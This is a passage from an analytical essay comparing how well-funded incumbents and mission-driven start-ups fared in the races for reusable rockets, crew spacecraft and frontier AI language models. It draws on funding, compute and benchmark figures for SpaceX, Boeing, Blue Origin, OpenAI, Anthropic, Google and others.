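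The NASA figures below come mostly from *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), an official history of the agency's program to develop private cargo spacecraft. The estimate of Musk's investment is one *Discover* quoted in 2008.

| | SpaceX | Blue Origin | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's money | About $120 million by 2008 | More than $500 million by 2014, about $1 billion a year by 2017 | None |
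| NASA money for developing cargo spacecraft, 2006–12 | $396 million | None | None |
| NASA's main awards for developing crew spacecraft, 2010–12 | $515 million | About $26 million | About $570 million |
| NASA crew contract, 2014 | $2.6 billion | None | $4.2 billion |
| Staff | Under 100 in 2006, 3,000 in 2013 | About 400 in 2015, more than 10,000 by 2024 | About 160,000 in 2015 |

Until 2014 Blue Origin left its advantage in private money mostly unused. Bezos had spent an average of about $36 million a year, while SpaceX and NASA together spent $850 million over six years, or about $140 million a year, on the cargo program alone. SpaceX had about 4,000 employees when it landed its booster, according to Briefly's *The inside story of SpaceX's historic rocket landing that changed launch forever*. That was ten times as many as Blue Origin had, so by then the company with the poorer founder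 was the larger contender.

Money explains Blue Origin's later progress less well. The company received about $1 billion a year from Bezos but didn't reach orbit until 2025. Its New Glenn rocket is much larger than SpaceX's Falcon 9, and it was also developing engines and a moon lander, but the Falcon 9 had cost only about $400 million to develop.

### The same contract for Boeing and SpaceX

After the space shuttle's last flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats to the space station from Russia. In September 2014 it hired Boeing and SpaceX to fly its astronauts there instead. Fortune (2014) reported that the two contracts had the same requirements, that each company had proposed its own price, and that both spacecraft should be ready in 2017. Each company would have to fly two to six missions after its test flights. The contracts were fixed-price, as AIP noted, so each company would have to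 cover most overruns itself.

SpaceX flew its Crew Dragon without astronauts in March 2019, lost the capsule in an explosion during a ground test that April, and carried two astronauts to the station in May 2020. By September 2026 NASA (2026) was introducing the crew of its thirteenth regular Dragon mission.

Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the International Space Station on its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, because its clock was off by 11 hours. It carried two astronauts there in June 2024, but five thrusters cut out as it approached. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025 (Xinhua, *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner*, 2026). NASA later classed the flight as a type-A mishap, its most serious category (Adkison, *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch*, 2026). Boeing has lost more than $2 billion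 on the program.

Boeing received 60% more contract money than SpaceX but finished four years later. But SpaceX had a head start, because an earlier version of Dragon had been carrying cargo to the International Space Station since 2012. That experience probably explains some of the difference in both price and speed.

Henderson and Clark's theory fits Boeing's delay better than the replacement effect, which doesn't explain it because Boeing had no crew capsule of its own to protect. Starliner's first failure came from how two systems worked together, because the capsule took the wrong time from its rocket. The thruster failures were partly of this kind too. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, explains that heat vaporized some of the propellant before it could burn and made badly secured valve seals swell and block the flow. But new companies also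 make this kind of mistake, and one such mistake nearly ruined SpaceX.

### What a fourth failure would have meant

SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit. Musk gave the causes in IEEE Spectrum's *Risky Business*:

- In March 2006 a corroded nut cracked, leaking fuel caught fire, and the engine lost power after 30 seconds.
- In March 2007 liquid oxygen sloshed in its tank and made the second stage wobble until its engine went out.
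- In August 2008 a new type of engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down, so the first stage bumped into the second.

For the fourth launch, on September 28, 2008, SpaceX changed only the length of the pause before the stages separated, and the rocket reached orbit. On December 23, NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights.

In the popular version of the story, SpaceX had money for only one more launch. Musk said in a 2014 television interview that "a fourth failure would have been absolutely game over" (Brian Berger (2014), in *Why SpaceX's Elon Musk Says 2008 Was His 'Worst Year' Ever*). The journalist Eric Berger, who wrote a book about the company's early years, told PBS that SpaceX was weeks from missing payroll.

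Musk gave a different account in 2008, announcing right after the third failure that SpaceX had "more than sufficient funding", a fourth rocket almost ready and a fifth close behind (SpaceRef). He had just accepted $20 million from Founders Fund, an investment firm run by former PayPal colleagues. Two weeks later, he said he always kept enough cash or contracts for three more launches and would raise more money if the fourth failed, according to The Space Review's *Looking (far) ahead*. In his 2009 article for IEEE Spectrum, he recalled telling employees before the fourth launch that a fifth and sixth would follow if necessary.

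Musk had reasons to reassure customers in 2008, just as he did at Tesla that winter, when Tesla's accounts contradicted his optimism. A rough calculation supports the later story. If SpaceX's 500 or so employees each cost $100,000 a year, the $20 million would have covered their pay for less than five months. His 2008 claim counted contracts as well as cash, and customers might have canceled after a fourth failure. Still, SpaceX had already started building more rockets, and NASA was paying it for progress on the Falcon 9. A fourth failure would probably have left SpaceX looking for a rescue during a financial crisis, with Musk's fortune nearly gone.

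The NASA contract would also have been in doubt. It was for flights on the Falcon 9, which had not yet flown. NASA was willing to take that kind of risk, since on the same day it gave Orbital Sciences $1.9 billion for flights on another unfinished rocket. But Orbital had been reaching orbit for 18 years, while SpaceX would have failed in all four of its attempts.

So luck mattered a great deal. Suppose the fourth launch had a 60% chance of success, because the fix was simple, and SpaceX had a one in three chance of surviving another failure. Its overall chance of survival in August 2008 would have been about 73%. With more pessimistic guesses of 40% and one in ten, it would have been 46%. SpaceX could easily have gone bankrupt even if a forecaster had been right that it was the strongest start-up.

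Luck seems to have had less influence on which type of firm landed a booster first. The next company to land one was Blue Origin, another entrant with a rich founder and a mission. If SpaceX had failed, the main effect might have been to delay reusable boosters by years.

### Why SpaceX was faster

SpaceX and Blue Origin both had a mission, so having one can't explain the gap between them. Their working methods differed more. SpaceX built rockets with some spare strength, flew them early and changed them after seeing what went wrong. A NASA manager quoted by Hackler contrasted this with the agency's habit of perfecting a design before building it. Blue Origin, whose motto means "step by step, ferociously", first spent years on a suborbital rocket.

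Stakes may have caused part of this difference. SpaceX needed paying customers, who wanted satellites in orbit, while Blue Origin could take its time as long as Bezos kept funding it. Patience can also help, as it did with Google's driverless cars, whose owner was equally patient. A patient owner probably helps more when a project would otherwise run out of money than when it merely lacks a deadline.

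Testing quickly also requires enough money to survive failures. SpaceX's newest rocket, Starship, failed three test flights in a row in 2025 before two successful ones, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Three failures had nearly put SpaceX out of business in 2008, but by 2025 it could afford to spend $3 billion a year on developing Starship.

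Another explanation is the type of contract. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee, so delays cost the company little. Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps what it saves. NASA used a cost model to estimate that developing the Falcon 9 in its usual way would cost between $443 million and $4 billion. The actual cost was about $400 million. The tenfold saving that people quote uses the top of NASA's range, while the bottom implies a saving of only about 10%. Fixed prices alone don't explain why SpaceX beat Boeing, since both had fixed-price contracts for the crew spacecraft. Boeing may have been slower to adapt because it was used to cost-plus work.

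NASA gave SpaceX technical help as well as money. Its engineers spent six years advising SpaceX on the cargo spacecraft. It also shared its heat-shield material and tested SpaceX's docking sensor on two shuttle flights. Musk said that SpaceX "could not have started" without NASA. But SpaceX paid $454 million of the cargo program's costs, more than NASA did, and NASA released its share only as the company met agreed targets, so SpaceX had to start paying for the work itself.

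### Kistler, Beal and other rocket companies that failed

Kistler Aerospace, founded in 1993, wanted to build a fully reusable rocket and had managers from the Apollo and shuttle programs. It went bankrupt in 2003 with more than $600 million in debt, though by 2004 it had finished 75% of the hardware and 85% of the design. NASA planned to help by buying flight data from Kistler without inviting other bids. SpaceX objected to the plan, and NASA lost the case.

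In 2006 NASA chose Kistler, by then under new owners, and SpaceX for its cargo program. Kistler had to raise $500 million privately but found only $300 million. Its president blamed NASA for not guaranteeing future orders. Rules on foreign ownership and the start of the mortgage crisis also discouraged investors. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, and the remains of the parent company sold for $25,000 in 2011.

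Kistler had as much at stake as SpaceX, a more complete rocket and the same government partner, but it lacked a founder who could pay for early failures himself. Still, a rich founder wasn't enough. Andrew Beal, a Texas banker, started Beal Aerospace in 1997 and closed it in 2000, complaining that private companies couldn't compete with NASA-subsidized rockets. SpaceX later bought its test site. Rotary Rocket, which planned a reusable spacecraft with helicopter blades, ran out of money at about the same time. Virgin Orbit, backed by the billionaire Richard Branson, reached orbit in 2021 but went bankrupt two years later.

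Kistler, Beal, Rotary and SpaceX were start-ups that each depended on its first rocket, and only SpaceX reached orbit. Counting less famous failures would lower the success rate. In CBS News' *Extended transcript*, Musk estimated that SpaceX had been 90% likely to fail when he founded it.

### Blue Origin and Boeing in 2026

Blue Origin's progress stopped on May 28, 2026, when a New Glenn exploded during an engine test. The explosion damaged the company's only working launch pad for the rocket (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). The company traced the cause to an oxygen valve in one of the engines (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion*, 2026). It hoped to fly again by the end of the year, but by November it was aiming for January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters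 Reports*, 2026). SpaceX, by contrast, launched 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, 157 of them on used boosters (Miami Herald).

Boeing is still larger than SpaceX by revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $24.19 billion, according to Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026). SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, reported revenue of $18.67 billion for all of 2025 (MicroVentures).

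Boeing plans to fly Starliner without a crew around January 2027 and with astronauts in 2028. NASA has bought three more Dragon missions, with an option for another three. Emily B notes that SpaceX intends to retire Dragon by 2030. If both companies keep to their plans, Boeing could take over the route that SpaceX opened.

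## AI language models: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. With further training, it can hold a conversation, solve problems and write software. Google published the design that nearly all of these models use, but start-ups reached the later milestones first.

| Milestone | First firm | Type of contender |
|---|---|---|
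| The transformer, the design behind modern language models | Google, in June 2017 | Large incumbent |
| A model that could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples | OpenAI, with GPT-3 in May 2020 | Start-up with an incumbent's money |
| A chatbot with a mass audience | OpenAI, with ChatGPT in November 2022 | Start-up with an incumbent's money |
| A public model trained to reason at length | OpenAI, with o1-preview in September 2024 | Start-up with an incumbent's money |
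| The top score on a broad test of abilities in late November 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2 | Start-up with incumbents' money |

Google counts as the incumbent because people already used its search engine for many of the questions they now ask chatbots. The label fits less well for coding, where Google had no existing product to lose.

### From the transformer to GPT-3

Before 2017 most language programs read a sentence one word at a time, which wasted chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer processes all the words together, using a calculation called attention. Take the word "bank" in "she sat on the river bank":

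1. The program computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query for "bank" with the key for each word in the sentence and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. "River" might get 0.6 and "sat" 0.05.
3. It averages the values using those weights. The new description of "bank" contains a lot of "river", which separates it from the kind of bank that holds money.

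A large transformer has dozens of layers. The calculations in each layer run side by side, so a lab with more chips can train on more text in the same time. The transformer thus made money more useful in this race than before.

The transformer took few resources to invent. Eight researchers at Google trained their best translation model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days, then published the method for anyone to use.

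OpenAI was then a nonprofit. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but it later said it had received only about $135 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also built it a supercomputer. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. This gave OpenAI a reason to bet on one very large model.

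Researchers commonly estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values the model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it reads. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, more than 10,000 times as many as the first transformer. Outsiders estimated that this cost around $5 million. Google spent $27.6 billion on research and development in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, so it could easily have paid for such a model. OpenAI built one first by putting most of its resources into one approach, as Apple did with the iPhone.

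### Why Google held back its chatbot

Google had a chatbot well before ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA in May 2021, and in April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had pressed Google to release their chatbot. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to found the start-up Character.AI.

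OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users within five days. *The Atlantic* later reported that OpenAI had hurried the release because it heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, so OpenAI may have been most worried about another start-up. Alphabet spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022, while OpenAI reportedly lost about $540 million that year.

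One explanation for Google's delay is that it was protecting its search revenue, which was $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's total. A chatbot gives one answer instead of a page of links, which leaves less room for advertisements, and Alphabet's chairman told Reuters that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. The timing also fits. Google waited while no rival was close, but within weeks of ChatGPT's launch it declared an internal emergency, and ten weeks after the launch it announced its own chatbot, Bard. However, Google could have released LaMDA as a separate product, and accounts of its refusal mention safety, not advertising. Google had also added an earlier transformer, BERT, to its search engine in 2019.

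Concern about reputation explains the refusal more directly. Jeffrey Dean, the engineer who had left Digital for Google and by then ran its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a wrong answer would harm Google more than it would harm a start-up. He was soon proved right when Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. A lab can also hold back when it has no old product to protect. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research.

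Google also divided its effort between two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which built separate language models and competed for the same chips. Google merged them in April 2023 and released their first joint model, Gemini, that December. The division helps explain why Google took a year to answer ChatGPT, but not why it kept LaMDA private, since LaMDA already worked.

Caution best explains the original delay, and the search business gave Google more reason to be cautious because its advertising revenue depended on people trusting its answers. The first two explanations therefore overlap. The feared loss has been slow to appear, and search revenue had risen to $198 billion by 2024.

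### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

OpenAI reached the next milestone by changing how it trained its models. It trained o1 with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out long attempts at problems whose answers a computer could check, and OpenAI adjusted it to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. On a 2024 competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

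*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best score on the group's own capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

DeepSeek, one of the poorer labs, was the first to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model. The lab, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, showed its model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI and a month before Google. The finished version, R1, came out in January 2025 for anyone to download, and it about matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics. Investors had assumed that frontier models needed ever more chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

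DeepSeek had put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million. The company said this figure left out research and failed experiments, and it also left out the purchase of the chips, but many people took it as the price of reaching the frontier. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's example that the approach worked, which saved it from paying to explore approaches that didn't.

Followers have not stayed that close. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, or weights its maker had promised to release, was 12 points behind the leader on a new version of its index, compared with 3 points on the previous version. The new version relies more on private questions, which labs cannot train for, so part of the 12-point gap may have existed all along.

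### What each lab had, and how well its models did

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of the five richest American developers uses, including both owned and rented chips. It measures this in **H100-equivalents**, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI (2026) divides each kind of chip's peak speed by the H100's, so one of Google's recent TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from the companies' electricity use, spending and data centers.

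The table shows the estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) alongside scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* for Anthropic, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for OpenAI, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) for Google, and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) for Meta.

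| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Best score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 44 (Muse Wonder) |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | No higher than 50 in October |

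The three labs with the most computing power also had the three best models, but the smallest of the three was first. Meta had five-sixths of Anthropic's estimated capacity and scored 21 points less. (Its score is for the standard Muse Wonder, not the version it calls Full.)

The order of the top three changes quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index on October 27. Google had taken the lead a day later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but was third by mid-November. Google had rejoined the top three only in September, after more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on another benchmark, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) describes as covering the most valuable kinds of work.

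Released models also don't fully show who is ahead, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use stronger ones internally. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The comparison favors Anthropic because it tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one.

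The computing estimates are nearly a year older than the scores, and the computing gap between Anthropic and OpenAI has probably narrowed since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic reportedly doubled its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some forecasters expected the two companies to finish 2026 with similar capacity.

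Google and Meta appear to have more resources, but as with Nokia's phone research, each company's total budget overstates what reached the frontier project. At the start of 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion on equipment and buildings that year, and Meta $115–135 billion. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, but Epoch AI guesses that less than half of that served DeepMind. About half went to Google's cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, and some of the rest ran services such as recommendations. Meta also needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

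The smaller labs divide their computing power too. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity to serve customers.

### How much of the progress came from computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of computing power from the effect of better methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of its training compute. Their regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, divides the differences in score among four causes:

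1. How much training compute the model used.
2. When it came out, which captures improvements that spread to every developer.
3. Which company made it, which captures methods the company keeps to itself.
4. Whatever is left, which belongs to the individual model.

In the regression, ten times as much training compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

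To study the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, so the odds of a right answer became about 13 times as high. The next table converts the study's results into the same terms.

| Cause | Effect on the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much training compute | Multiplied by 18 |
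| Improvements shared by all developers | Multiplied by 2 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | Multiplied by 1.3 |
| Features of the two individual models | Multiplied by 0.3 |

Training compute alone would have produced more improvement than actually occurred. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to this compute, and conclude that no firm is likely to stay ahead without superior access to computing power.

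Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more. Microsoft, which specialized in small models, got as much out of each computing operation as a typical small developer got out of 60. DeepSeek's figure was only 2.3, which is surprisingly low for a lab famous for thrift. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

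The study's coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times. The margins of error are far wider than the differences between these labs, so the study cannot show which leading lab has the best methods.

The result at the frontier also depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI never published. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, training compute would have multiplied the odds by about 8 instead of 18, and would still be the largest cause. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they dropped the closed models with estimated compute.

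A more serious limitation is that the study excluded reasoning models, because it had no data on the computing power they use while answering. When it added ten of them as a check, training compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but it accounted for less of that progress.

### The models that used less than outsiders thought

Kaplan (2026), writing in December as Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated the training compute and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability.

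The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Before the disclosure, *model size scaling in 2023 2031* had put one of them, Mythos 5, at about 13 times that amount.

Kaplan's best evidence is about OpenAI's models. A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss measures its prediction error, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, as 机器之心 reports them.

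| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but both reasoning models scored higher. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4.5 as their final frontier model. OpenAI had already released o1 by then, so excluding reasoning models left out a large improvement that had little to do with a bigger first stage.

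Kaplan has an interest in the argument, because he was explaining why Anthropic preferred a broader measure after OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs set their limits by pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as writing that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." The pattern in OpenAI's own published losses supports him on that point.

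Other estimates of the role of algorithms are also higher than the 809-model study's. That study implies that shared improvements made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six times. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of progress.

Still, computing power could have driven most of the growth over several years without determining which lab leads today. Age explains nearly all of the height difference between five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, but very little of who is tallest within either group. Training compute rose 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, enough to outweigh everything else, but the leading labs have much more similar amounts at any one time.

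OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.5 times Anthropic's. If their training runs had differed by the same ratio, the regression would predict an advantage of about three percentage points for a model scoring around 50%. A 41-fold difference in efficiency, which can occur between two models from the same company, would raise that score to 78%. A lab with slightly less capacity can therefore lead if its latest training recipe is better.

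Computing power still matters to the order of the leaders, because labs find better recipes by running experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments, not final training runs. A single training run is therefore a poor guide to the resources behind it, just as a successful drug's manufacturing cost is a poor guide to the cost of discovering it.

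### Dependence on AI, missions and staff

The Google, Meta and xAI labs belong to companies with large businesses outside AI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet still earns more than half of its revenue from search advertising. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has rocket and satellite internet businesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose survival depended most on winning, held the top two places on the index in late November 2026. But Google, which could survive without winning, was only a point behind OpenAI, and by then neither start-up was poor. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later, according to Epoch AI.

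The labs' stated missions do little to tell them apart. OpenAI promises that artificial general intelligence will benefit all of humanity, Google DeepMind aims to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, Meta offers "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and xAI set out to understand the universe. A lab's sacrifices for its mission are more informative. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and OpenAI reached the mass audience first. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. If Anthropic keeps that promise, it will have slowed down for its mission at least twice.

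A mission may also help a lab keep its staff. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire published measurements based on people's employment histories.

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years | Engineers who moved to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | Almost 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 64% | Not given |

The one-sided flow fits the idea that people wanted to work for Anthropic in particular, but it could have other causes. A fast-growing company hires more people than it loses, and Google and OpenAI had more engineers who could leave. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, so joining it did not necessarily mean giving up money. DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did.

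Meta provided a better test in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed users. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new laboratory. It then made offers to researchers elsewhere, some worth more than $100 million according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than a dozen people left OpenAI for Meta, but others refused.

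Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down an offer from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over several years, though Meta disputed the figure. He joined Meta two months after the refusal became public, which suggests that a mission can delay a departure without preventing it.

Meta's spending had not put it near the frontier by November 2026, although a year is a short time to rebuild a laboratory. xAI also had trouble keeping people. Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026, less than three years after it started.

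### Rivals that supply one another

Several of the richest contenders lend their strength to the start-ups they compete with:

- Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and held about 27% of it after a reorganization in October 2025. The next month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.
- Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. It also built a campus in Indiana where Anthropic was using about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year later. In February 2026 it agreed to supply OpenAI too.
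- Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, supplies it with chips, and signed a cloud agreement with OpenAI that year.
- SpaceX agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents capacity to Google.

The details of the Indiana campus and of the 2026 agreements come from Epoch AI, and SpaceX's deal with Google from Epoch AI.

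A cloud company can earn money from the race whoever wins, just as an incumbent may prefer to license an invention instead of racing for it. Google's shares in Anthropic would also offset part of any search revenue it lost to Claude. The case for ranking contenders by their owners' wealth is weaker because some of Google's and Amazon's wealth funds Anthropic.

SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 to a leading rival is the most revealing. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. A company that believed its future depended on having the best model would be unlikely to rent out that much computing power to a competitor. SpaceX is still competing, since it is expanding Colossus 2, but it evidently valued the rent more than a faster start.

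The start-ups depend on rivals for chips, and those rivals could charge more or favor their own laboratories when chips are scarce. Epoch AI reported that chip rental prices had risen about 30% in early 2026, and thought Anthropic might be paying SpaceX well above the usual rate. Using several suppliers partly protects a start-up.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 reduces that dependence because the company can now raise money from public investors who do not sell competing models. The Associated Press described the offering, worth about $81 billion, as the largest on record. Even the cash Anthropic held before the listing would have paid for more than five years of computing at its mid-2026 rate, although that rate is rising fast.

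Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it must report its results every quarter, and a falling share price could make a pause for safety harder to defend. Its employees can also sell their shares more easily. Some may leave once they no longer need the salary, as some of Google's driverless-car engineers did when they became rich.

### Is there a minimum budget?

Having their survival at stake has not been enough for labs with much less money to reach the frontier first. The chatbot start-up Inflection raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its 70 employees, and paid about $650 million for its technology and related rights. Adept, another start-up from the same period, raised about $400 million before Amazon hired its founders.

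Safe Superintelligence has perhaps the purest mission in the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until it is finished. By spring 2025 the company had raised $3 billion, about what OpenAI planned to spend on computing every three weeks in 2026. One of its three founders left for Meta in the summer of 2025.

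Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that the gap is smaller than it looks, because large labs spend much of their money on serving customers and on many separate projects. He has a point, but OpenAI still spent roughly $8 billion in 2025 on the half of its computing that did not go to customers.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Its first product, released that October, helped customers adapt other labs' models. In January 2026 two more of its co-founders returned to OpenAI. Neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence had a model among the top six on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. Safe Superintelligence never planned to release a model early, so its absence from the top six is weak evidence about its research.

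These cases suggest that a lab needs a minimum of resources to reach the frontier, but that the minimum is not fixed. OpenAI led the field at the end of 2023 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what SpaceXAI had two years later. DeepSeek came close to the frontier in January 2025 with far less money than the American leaders, after OpenAI had shown what to try. The top three labs in late 2026 had each probably been using around a million H100-equivalents or more a year earlier, so that amount may have been necessary by then. It was not sufficient, because Meta probably had about as many and was not in the top three.

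## What the cases show together, and what they imply for transformative AI

The clearly richest contender did not come first in any of the six races, and start-ups won four of them. For each race, the table uses the milestone closest to a working replacement for the old technology. It ranks the winner against the main contenders of the time, first by how much the whole firm could spend and then by its survival stake. The ranks are rough judgments.

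| Milestone | Winner | Rank in resources | Rank in stakes | Kind of firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion car with a range above 200 miles, 2008 | Tesla | Last of 3 | First | Start-up |
| Search ranking good enough to make people switch, 2000 | Google | Last of 5 | First | Start-up |
| Touchscreen phone with a full web browser, 2007 | Apple | Third of 5 | Fourth of 5 | Diversifying entrant |
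| Paid public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel, 2020 | Waymo | Near the top | Near the bottom | Diversifying entrant |
| Landing an orbital booster, 2015 | SpaceX | Second of 3 | First | Start-up |
| Chatbot with a mass audience, 2022 | OpenAI | Third of 4 | Joint first | Start-up with an incumbent's money |

A different but equally reasonable milestone for each race changes most of the results.

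| Alternative milestone | Winner | Kind of firm | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market electric car, 2010 | Nissan | Large incumbent | No |
| Large, fast web index, 1995 | Digital | Diversifying entrant | No |
| Smartphones selling in the tens of millions, 2006 | Nokia | Large incumbent | No |
| 250,000 driverless rides a week, 2025 | Waymo | Diversifying entrant | Yes |
| Astronauts in a privately developed spacecraft, 2020 | SpaceX | Start-up | Yes |
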